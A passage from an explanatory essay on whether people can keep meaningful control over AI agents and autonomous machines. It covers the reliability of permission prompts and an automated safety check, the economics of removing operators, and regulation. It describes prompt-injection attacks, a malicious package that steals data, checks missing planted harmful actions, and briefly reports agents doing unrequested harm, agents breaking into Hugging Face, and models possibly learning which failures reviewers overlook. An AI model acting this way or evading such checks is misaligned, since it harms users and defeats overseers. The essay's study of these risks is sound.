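so out of 100 dangerous commands, testers at the average rate would let 86 through and the check 11. Testers early in a session would miss 83, and those past their fiftieth prompt 95. Tiredness or boredom therefore accounts for only about 12 of the 95. Most of the failure was there from the start, and a well-rested reviewer would still miss five commands in six.

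The check is far from sufficient either. If an agent proposed ten dangerous commands and the check had an independent 89% chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one got through would be

1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 69%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run longer, so it had an interest in this result. The hired testers had no projects of their own at stake, and a developer who knows which database holds real customer records might notice a threat to it that a tester would miss. The detection rates are also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, but doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes.

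Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This points the same way, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different jobs. An AI model also graded the sessions.

Agents also face deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that the agent will obey them. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none worked. The check contributed little to this result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed. Another firm, Apollo Research, tested the check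 itself by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of these actions before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted on his blog that automated checks work better than constant requests for approval, but wanted independent confirmation of the results on attacks. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running a test, and the program that downloads them secretly steals data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch this. His solution is to run agents without access to anything they could use to do harm, which protects him whether or not anyone notices the attack.

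Auto mode has been the default on most individual and team plans since 14 August 2026. When a command is blocked in this mode, Claude looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve commands by hand again. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Prompts and plans

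Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate does not by itself show carelessness, since nearly all the commands are probably harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But the experiment shows that people also approve dangerous commands. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a certain kind of command.

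The same users reject 39% of plans, which they are well placed to judge because they know what they wanted. Suppose a developer asks for a faster checkout page and the agent proposes removing the gift-message box. No automated check would flag this, since removing the box is safe and easy to undo, but the developer knows that customers like it. Permission prompts can be harder to judge, because the developer may have to know what an obscure command does to files that the agent created ten minutes earlier.

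People therefore seem most useful for deciding what the agent should do, and least useful for spotting a rare dangerous step among many routine ones. But Anthropic planted no dangerous steps in the plans, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often people would have caught one.

### How automation wears down the person watching it

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, affects experts too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and those with more experience were affected less but still affected. In another experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given a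 deliberately imperfect one. Improving the AI can make its supervisor less attentive, which may cancel some of the gain.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Automating a job leaves the operator with the cases the machine can't handle. But an operator who no longer does the routine work loses the skill to do it and loses track of what the machine is doing. So when the machine fails, an operator who is out of practice has to solve the hardest problems. Auto mode partly shares this problem, because it returns control to the user after repeated blocks, when the session is probably at its most confusing.

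Mitchell and colleagues (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue a goal while following a long stream of actions and judging the safety of each, and the actions often come faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, trust the agent's plan to describe what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over months, they may also lose the knowledge they need to notice mistakes, and beginners who start with agents may never acquire it.

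Training could make careless review worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approval will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which encourage less careful reading. A model might also learn which failures people tend to overlook.

Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. The study of Anthropic's testers shows that attention fails within a single session, but 50 prompts are too few to show a lasting loss of skill. For evidence of lasting loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and early studies such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a prediction, which they present as a possibility.

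The proposed remedies are for both the companies that build agents and the employers that use them. A reviewer could write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change the decision. The agent could submit a finished batch of related changes instead of interrupting at every step. Employers could plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it.

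Anthropic's figures suggest that measures that change the task, such as asking for fewer decisions or making people commit to a view first, have more room to help than breaks and rotation. Breaks and rotation might keep a reviewer near the 17% that testers caught early on, which is still very poor. However, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. They have not tested the full set of measures on people supervising agents.

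Critics of Mitchell and colleagues say that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, whereas with an agent the person must decide whether to let it act, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The reply is reasonable, but people can also adapt by giving up approval prompts and supervising in another way, as experienced users in Anthropic's February 2026 usage study had done.

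### Direct control and routine approval

The safety evidence counts mainly against routine approval, where a person answers many small requests, almost all of them harmless, about work the machine has planned. The instruments of a da Vinci surgical robot, by contrast, stay still until the surgeon moves, so a lapse of attention usually stops the work instead of letting it continue unchecked. The surgeon also sees the effect of each cut immediately and practises the skill in every operation. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor Bainbridge's argument gives much reason to distrust this arrangement.

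Tool AI is more exposed to this problem because Karnofsky's user chooses among plans that a machine has worked out, much as most of the people in the 2024 review made a final choice after seeing an AI's advice. Those experiments suggest that the user will tend to make the decision worse when the tool is the better judge. Supporters can answer that they want the person there for safety, and that preventing a disaster is worth losing a few points of accuracy. That is a good answer if the person does prevent the disaster, but a reviewer who refuses only one dangerous command in seven provides too little protection to justify lowering the quality of the work.

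Some of the protection that tool AI offers does not depend on anyone's vigilance. A program that has no way to delete a database can't delete one, even if its user would have approved the command without reading it. Such limits are a better argument for tool AI than the user's alertness.

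## Whether competition removes the operator

Once engineers have limited what a machine can reach, keeping the limit costs almost nothing, but a company must pay an operator for every hour the machine runs. Gwern expects competition to eliminate that expense almost everywhere. Companies have spent several years choosing between human-directed and autonomous machines on the road, in the home and in software, so his prediction can be tested against their choices.

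### When a company gains by switching

Suppose an operator earns w dollars an hour. Under direct control, one operator runs one machine, so each machine-hour costs w in labour. If one operator can look after N machines, labour costs w/N per machine-hour, and the company saves

w − w/N = w(1 − 1/N).

The machine may also get more done when it does not wait for a person. Call the value of that extra output g. Against these gains, the company has to set any extra failures. If autonomy adds f failures per machine-hour, each failure does L dollars of harm, and the company pays a share s of the harm, then switching pays when

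w(1 − 1/N) + g > s × f × L.

Two invented cases illustrate the condition. In both, operators earn $20 an hour, autonomy lets one operator look after ten machines instead of one, and the machines work no faster, so autonomy saves $18 per machine-hour.

The first machine is a hotel delivery robot. Without its own operator, it gets stuck one extra time every ten hours, costing its owner $30 in staff time and refunds. That comes to $3 an hour, so the owner lets the operator go. The second is a crane on a building site. Without its operators, it causes one extra serious accident every 100,000 hours, at $5 million each. That comes to $50 an hour, and a builder who had to pay all of it would keep the operators. If injured passers-by and public hospitals bore 70% of the harm, the builder would pay only $15 an hour and would let the operators go.

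| Per machine-hour | Delivery robot | Crane, builder pays for all harm | Crane, builder pays 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage saved by switching | $18 | $18 | $18 |
| Extra harm the company pays for | $3 | $50 | $15 |
| Extra harm others bear | $0 | $0 | $35 |
| Company's choice | Switch | Keep the operators | Switch |
| Effect of switching on everyone together | $15 gain | $32 loss | $32 loss |

With these figures, the builder switches whenever it pays for less than 36% of the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would not protect the operators forever. If better software cut the extra accidents to one in 500,000 hours, they would cost $10 an hour, and even a fully liable builder would switch, with good reason.

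A company without rivals could keep its operators out of caution or principle. But suppose several companies rent delivery robots to hotels, each making a profit of $10 per machine-hour. One of them switches to autonomous robots, gains $15 an hour and cuts its price by $12. A competitor that keeps its operators must match the new price, and then loses $2 an hour.

Going from one machine per operator to three saves 67% of the wage cost per machine. Going from three to ten saves another 23%, and removing the operator entirely would save at most the remaining 10%. Companies therefore have a strong wage incentive to end direct control but a weak one to dismiss the last supervisor, unless waiting for that person slows the machines down, as Amdahl's law describes.

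### Remote drivers and remote advisers

In remote driving, a distant person directly controls a driverless car by steering, braking and accelerating. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and the person advises it. Around 2019 many companies were working on remote driving. Mobility Engineering's *Teleoperations Will Keep Humans in the AV Loop* describes a truck that Starsky Robotics sent more than nine miles along the Florida Turnpike with nobody on board, using a mixture of software and a remote operator. Starsky's technology chief thought a human in the loop was "the only viable solution".

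Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, chose assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote staff answer when a car asks for information, and the car can reject what they suggest. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some of those cars are always parked, so mileage gives a better idea of the workload. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week, which works out at

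4,000,000 / (70 × 168 hours) ≈ 340 miles per hour of staff time.

If moving cars average 15 miles an hour, each adviser covers about 23 of them. At equal wages, Waymo would avoid about 96% of the cost of putting a driver in every car, although it still has to pay people to clean, charge and repair them. The same 70 people covered over 400,000 rides a week, or 34 rides for each hour of staff time, so an adviser who cost $30 an hour would add less than a dollar to each fare.

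A company can also hire people further away if they advise its cars rather than steer them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's advisers work in the Philippines. Wages there are much lower. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds for staff abroad and 150 for those in the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, so a company that steered its cars from abroad would have little margin.

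The ratio of staff to cars does not show how often the cars need help. Markey asked seven companies for that figure and all refused. If Waymo's advisers were busy every minute and each request took one minute, its cars would request help about once every six miles. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) concludes from the ratio that the software handles the vast majority of situations alone. That is probably right, since even in this extreme case an adviser would be involved for about one minute in 23. Still, requesting help every six miles is very different from requesting it every thousand.

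Companies still keep some direct control as a backup. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo told Markey that some of its American staff could move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour but had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Remote advice can also do harm. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote adviser, although the companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous guidance.

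Waymo has kept growing, and had 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record of more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, but that nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger. A taxi company would have had to pay drivers for those miles, while Waymo pays only for the car and can tolerate the waste more easily.

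### A company that still sells remote driving

Vay's car rental business in Las Vegas relies on direct human control (Vay, 2026). A remote driver brings an electric car to the customer, who drives it for the trip. A remote driver then takes the car away, so the customer doesn't have to look for parking. By April 2026 the company had 175 cars and had completed more than 60,000 rides. It says it charges about half as much as ride-hailing.

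The arrangement works because a Vay remote driver who has delivered one car can immediately take over another across town (96.3 KKLZ, *Las Vegas rolls out remote controlled electric car service*, 2025). Suppose the customer drives for 45 minutes of every hour, and delivery and collection take the other 15. One remote driver can then serve four cars, which cuts the wage bill per car by 75% without ever giving the software control. A company can therefore raise N by using direct control for only a small part of the job.

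Vay's head of communications told the station that users find human involvement reassuring, and that people easily handle roadworks and badly parked vehicles, which autonomous cars take longer to learn. Driverless services in Las Vegas are now testing both advantages. Waymo opened driverless rides there in September 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*), and Motional put driverless cars on the Uber app on 2 December (Modern Robotics, 2026, *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas*). Uber riders matched with a Motional car can switch to a human driver, so the share who do would be a good measure of how much people value having one.

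Vay may survive as a cheap way to rent a car, since its customers do most of the driving themselves, but it would have an obvious reason to adopt software that could deliver the cars safely. Another remote-driving company, Phantom Auto, closed after seven years and about $95 million of investment, according to CTech. Its founder blamed market conditions and a lack of funding. These two companies are not enough evidence to judge whether remote driving can last as a business, but Waymo's driverless fleet is more than twenty times the size of Vay's.

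### Operators who train their replacements

The makers of humanoid robots have a reason to employ operators that has nothing to do with safety. When an operator guides a robot through a chore, the company can record the movements and train software on them. If each hour of recordings is worth d dollars, the condition for switching becomes

w(1 − 1/N) + g > s × f × L + d.

At first d may exceed the whole wage, so a company will pay people to do work that brings in no revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. As the collection of recordings grows, each new one is worth less, and the software trained on them raises N. Direct control is then a stage in building the autonomous machine, and each hour of it shortens the time until the operator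 is no longer needed.

1X's home robot NEO shows how this works in a product. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) recounts that when The Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, a person in another room was operating it with a headset and hand controllers. 1X describes NEO as autonomous by default, but customers can book an employee to guide it through a chore it does not know, which gives 1X data and teaches the robot the chore.

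Figure, another manufacturer, may need fewer such sessions. It reports that training its software first on videos of people raised the robot's success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. An attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The company ran these tests itself, and 56% is still far too low for a robot to work without help. Suppose an operator had to redo every failed chore through the robot, taking as long as the robot's own attempt. Every 100 chores would then occupy the robot for the length of 144 attempts and the operator for 44, so one operator could serve about three robots. At a 95% success rate, one operator could serve 21.

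Chinese competitions have begun to push teams towards autonomy. At the first humanoid half-marathon, in 2025, almost every robot had someone running behind it with a controller, according to *扔掉遥控器，是具身智能的终极关卡*, a column about robots and their remote controls (巨潮WAVE, 2026). In 2026 the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. A remotely controlled robot finished first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the multiplier raised its time to about 58 minutes, and an autonomous robot won with 50 minutes 26 seconds. At that year's World Humanoid Robot Games, 23 of the 30 competitive events required full autonomy, whereas most events the year before had let teams choose.

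These contests are better evidence of what the industry wants than of what works best. Without the penalty, the remotely controlled robot would have won by about two minutes. Its operator steered it around bends and obstacles, while software moved its legs and kept it balanced. The autonomous competitors at the games also had help, including a detailed map of the stadium made in advance, and someone still had to send the start command. The column acknowledges that robots that succeed nearly every time in familiar places do much worse in new ones.

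Outsiders will find it hard to follow the change because companies often do not disclose whether a person or software is in control. Token Runner looked at ten promotional videos from robot manufacturers. For three of them, Figure stated that the robot was autonomous, but no manufacturer disclosed when a person was steering.

### Drones and broken links

Radio jamming can be a stronger reason than wages to remove a drone's operator. A pilot who flies a drone by radio loses control when someone drowns out the signal with noise on the same frequencies. Driverless cars that lose contact with their advisers usually pull over. A drone can similarly land or turn back, but then the jammer has succeeded in stopping it.

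Autonomy can reduce failures when an opponent jams the link between pilot and drone. Suppose jamming ends six in ten remotely piloted flights, while drones that can finish the route alone fail on three in ten. The fleet's owner would gain by switching to autonomous drones even if pilots worked for free. The advantage grows if the opponent jams more flights, so the pressure to remove the pilot comes from a rival's actions as well as from cost.

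The alternative is to protect the link between the operator and the drone. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that radio noise cannot disturb, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Jamming also threatens only the decisions that someone makes during the flight. A person can choose the destination before launch and let the machine steer, which replaces direct control with supervision. Jamming is therefore a much weaker argument for letting the machine choose the destination than for letting it steer.

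### How programmers give up approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models to measure how much freedom people give software agents. New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn on automatic approval.

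The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.) Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike working with an agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

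Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% involved a person in some way, which is a looser standard than requiring a person to approve each action. The true figure is probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones, where the work was hardest to understand.

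Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which helps to explain why companies tolerate so much autonomy. In the cost condition, L is usually small. But 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions in the sample, and Anthropic could not see what they led to. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can run the code to see if it works. Anthropic expects the change to be slower in law, medicine and finance, because checking the work there can take as much expertise as doing it.

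Anthropic reports a 25% rise in pull requests with auto mode, which falls under g in the cost condition. If auto mode caused the whole rise and the extra changes were as valuable as the rest, the gain would be worth $20 an hour for a programmer who costs $80. Cursor, a competitor, has also introduced an automatic mode, and reports that only about 7% of chats in that mode lead to any interruption.

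Programmers give up control of some tasks before others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own code, often with three or four sessions running, but goes back to checking each step when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. The cost condition implies carelessness about harm to others, but this engineer has to face the colleagues his mistakes would affect, and he would feel no such pressure from a stranger whose data leaked.

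### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether an agent can do a whole job without a person directing it. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The best score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November Anthropic announced 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

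A small rise in such a score can change a client's decision abruptly. The average project is worth $600. Suppose it costs $60 to have an agent attempt one and to check the result, and the client hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails. Trying the agent first then saves, on average,

success rate × $600 − $60.

| Date | Best agent's success rate | Average saving per project |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | −$45 |
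| July 2026 | 15.8% | $35 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | $188 |

On these assumptions, trying an agent saved money only if its success rate was above 10%, and the best agents passed that rate within the year. The saving depends on the cost of checking, which may be much higher for an architectural drawing than for a short animation. Agents may also succeed mostly on the cheaper projects, which would reduce the saving.

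The index does not measure how well a freelancer would do using the same agent as a tool. A client might get better work from that combination, and agents still fail on nearly three projects in five. But a freelancer who directs an agent has to charge for their time, and the client will compare that price with the cost of the agent alone.

### Slow and failed switches

Companies have often switched to automation later than the technology seemed to allow, and some have switched back. *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the Henn na Hotel in Japan got rid of 120 of its 240 robots in 2019 and gave their work to people. The receptionist robots could not understand basic questions, and the bedside assistants mistook snoring for a request and woke the guests. Each failure cost little, but they happened constantly, and the hotel itself bore the cost.

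Early autonomy can also need more labour than direct control. When Waymo launched its service in Arizona in 2018, each car carried a safety driver, so it saved no wages at all. Uber resumed testing that year with two in each car, after one of its vehicles had killed someone. With two people per machine, N is one half and the "saving" is

w(1 − 2) = −w,

so Uber was paying twice as much for labour as a taxi company. Only a business with patient investors can bear that for years, which may explain why so few companies have reached the stage where autonomy pays.

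In software, people are still needed in the later stages of production. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Those who used automatic code completion and agents that worked alongside them made 140% more commits (saved sets of changes). Adding agents that worked unattended raised the increase to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, because of the same bottleneck in human review that Chen and Stratton found.

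The last step, from supervised to unattended agents, raised commits from 2.4 times the original level to 2.8 times, a further gain of about 17%. Most of the benefit therefore came from tools that kept the developer present, which supports the case for tool AI. However, a 17% gain is enough to decide a contest between two otherwise equal companies. The review bottleneck keeps reviewers employed for now, but it also gives employers a strong reason to automate review next.

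Users also seem to give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Anthropic's February study found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and did not jump when a better model came out, which suggests that people needed time to trust the agents they already had.

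A small amount of supervision may last much longer than direct control because it is cheap. Cognicept, a company in Singapore, employed remote operators to rescue hotel delivery robots that got lost or stuck. Its chief executive estimated that it would take 300 to 500 robots to keep one operator busy full-time. At $20 an hour and 300 robots, an operator costs about 7 cents per robot-hour, so a hotel would save almost nothing by doing without one. Cognicept hoped its operators could cut failure rates from around 25% in some cases to 1%. But it was also training software on their rescues so that the robots could solve more of these problems alone.

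### When direct control lasts

Direct control is most stable when one person cannot usefully run several machines. This is still true of surgical robots working on soft tissue, so autonomy saves no wages there and may add failures. The stability lasts only until the machines' weaknesses are fixed, and in robotics, recordings of the operators' work help to fix them.

Human control can also last when the person's part is short and valuable. Vay pays for a few minutes of driving per rental, and a client may gladly pay an expert for an hour of choosing among an AI's designs. A tool that saves most of a person's time but leaves them the important choices is less likely to lose to an autonomous rival, because removing the person would save little more in wages.

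Serious failures give a company reason to keep a human operator only if the company suffers the harm and can foresee it. The hotel's managers heard complaints the next morning, but a company whose agent leaks customers' records may not find out for months, and the customers will bear much of the harm. Companies are most likely to give up direct control in work like this, where one person can start many agents, the output looks easy to check, and the worst failures are rare and harm others. Much software work fits that description, and so would many uses of more general AI.

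A company that wants to keep its AI as a directed tool can therefore do so cheaply in some markets but only at a loss in others, where competitors that switch to autonomous agents can charge less. To keep operators in those markets, somebody has to make every company pay for a larger share of the harm its AI causes, or forbid all of them to switch.

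## Whether law and liability can keep people in control

A government can make it less profitable for companies to remove their operators. Requiring a person can limit N, the number of machines each operator looks after. Liability raises s, the share of the harm that the company pays for. Regulators can also delay the saving by not allowing a machine to run without a person until it has built up a record.

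### Rules that require a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what people use the AI for and includes software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

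Most of this describes a human on the loop, so a company can use a system that acts by itself and still comply. The only passage that clearly puts people in the loop covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

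Article 14 also sets no ratio of people to machines. If the law limited each overseer to five machines, and overseers earned $20 an hour, every company would pay at least $4 in wages per machine-hour, and none could undercut the others by hiring fewer overseers. Without a limit, a company could assign one overseer to 1,000 machines and pay 2 cents per machine-hour. Unless courts interpret the word "effectively" strictly, the article will do little to change a company's decision.

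No company has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect in late July and postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. The weakest forbid decisions made solely by a machine, others require that an official be able to overrule the machine, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people can reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. Officials often overrule algorithms that are right,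 and explanations can make officials trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong.

Green's second criticism is that the rules make bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

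The person in the loop can also take the blame for the system's mistakes. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Permission prompts could create the same loophole for AI agents. A company could show a regulator that a person approves every command, even if that person would refuse only one in seven dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Mitchell and colleagues observe that existing frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

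Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. They would have to show that their proposed form of oversight works, and then get public approval. A regulator could apply the same idea to agents by planting dangerous commands and setting a minimum detection rate. This would be much better than only requiring someone to be present, but it might not keep people in control. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the planted commands, so it would meet an 80% standard that the human reviewers would fail. A law that kept the reviewers anyway would need another justification, such as a right to have a person decide one's case.

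### Human judgement in weapons

The AI Act exempts military systems. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not mean that a person must approve every target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Pentagon recognises semi-autonomous weapons (roughly a human in the loop), operator-supervised weapons (closest to a human on the loop) and fully autonomous weapons.

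The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, in a memorandum meant to remove barriers to rapid deployment. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that adversaries might trigger such incidents to get allies to restrict American use of their bases. The deadline fell in early September. The latest revision listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* is from January 2023.

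The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not define human judgment. If it passed, the Pentagon would have to keep the phrase but could still largely decide what it means.

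The Pentagon also wants more of these machines, and plans to have a new command for drones and other unmanned systems ready for initial operations by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Unlike a taxi company, which has to persuade an outside regulator to let it remove the driver, the Pentagon writes its own directive and grants its own waivers. The directive is therefore a weak restraint if commanders come to believe that human judgement is losing them battles.

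### Making developers pay

The main legal proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would leave companies free to choose which AI to build or operate, but make the most dangerous kind expensive. The law would treat AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence as "abnormally dangerous", much as American law treats explosives. Its developers and operators would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm it did even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases could lead to criminal penalties.

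Under ordinary American law, victims usually have to prove that somebody was at fault, which is hard with a system that nobody fully understands. If all victims suffered equal harm and only three in ten could prove fault, s would be about 0.3. Strict liability would move s towards 1. It would also address part of Green's complaint, since a developer could no longer escape liability just by blaming the user who approved a command.

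Companies could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable. A system is "passive" if it can do very little without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". This exemption comes closer than Article 14 to rewarding tool AI itself. An agent with permission prompts would not qualify if its user could turn them off with a keystroke.

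Aguirre also counts a system as highly autonomous if people can easily make it so. In 2025 he gave GPT-4 as an example of a model without high autonomy. The leading models of late 2026 would probably rate high on all three properties, so his proposal, which was aimed mainly at future systems, would now apply to the industry's most important products.

In the longer run, Aguirre also wants regulators to license AI. Developers would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

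| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| High in none of the three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| High in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| High in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| High in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
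| Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The computing limits are 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it. The second limit is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Aguirre's rough conversion. A few companies make nearly all such chips, and they could build in a lock that stops a chip from working unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission. The limits restrict how powerful and fast an AI can be, regardless of its autonomy, so they would prohibit an enormous model that only answered questions but allow a small agent to run unattended.

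Enforcement would be difficult because a victim has to know whose AI did the damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A developer in another country, or a thief running a stolen model, might never admit responsibility.

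The computing limits would also need agreement between the United States and China, and would weaken as programmers found ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general AI, the requirement would fall by a factor of 2.5³, or about 16, in three years. Regulators would then have to cut the training limit from 10²⁷ to about 6 × 10²⁵ to block equally capable models.

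The definitions will cause disputes too. A company might claim that an agent that does every kind of office work is narrow because it can't drive or cook. Aguirre accepts that firm lines are hard to draw and leaves much of the detail to industry standards, regulators and courts.

Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $2 billion runs an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the firm's expected loss is

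$2 billion / 1,000 = $2 million,

so s is only 0.4% even under strict liability. The firm would refuse to spend $10 million a year on operators who could remove the whole risk. Joint and several liability helps if the firm has a richer partner, such as a cloud-computing company, and the threat of prison may influence executives whom fines would not. But nobody could pay for the loss of control that Aguirre fears most. He accepts that liability is "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk", and proposes it partly because legislators could introduce it faster than a full system of regulation.

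### Permission in stages

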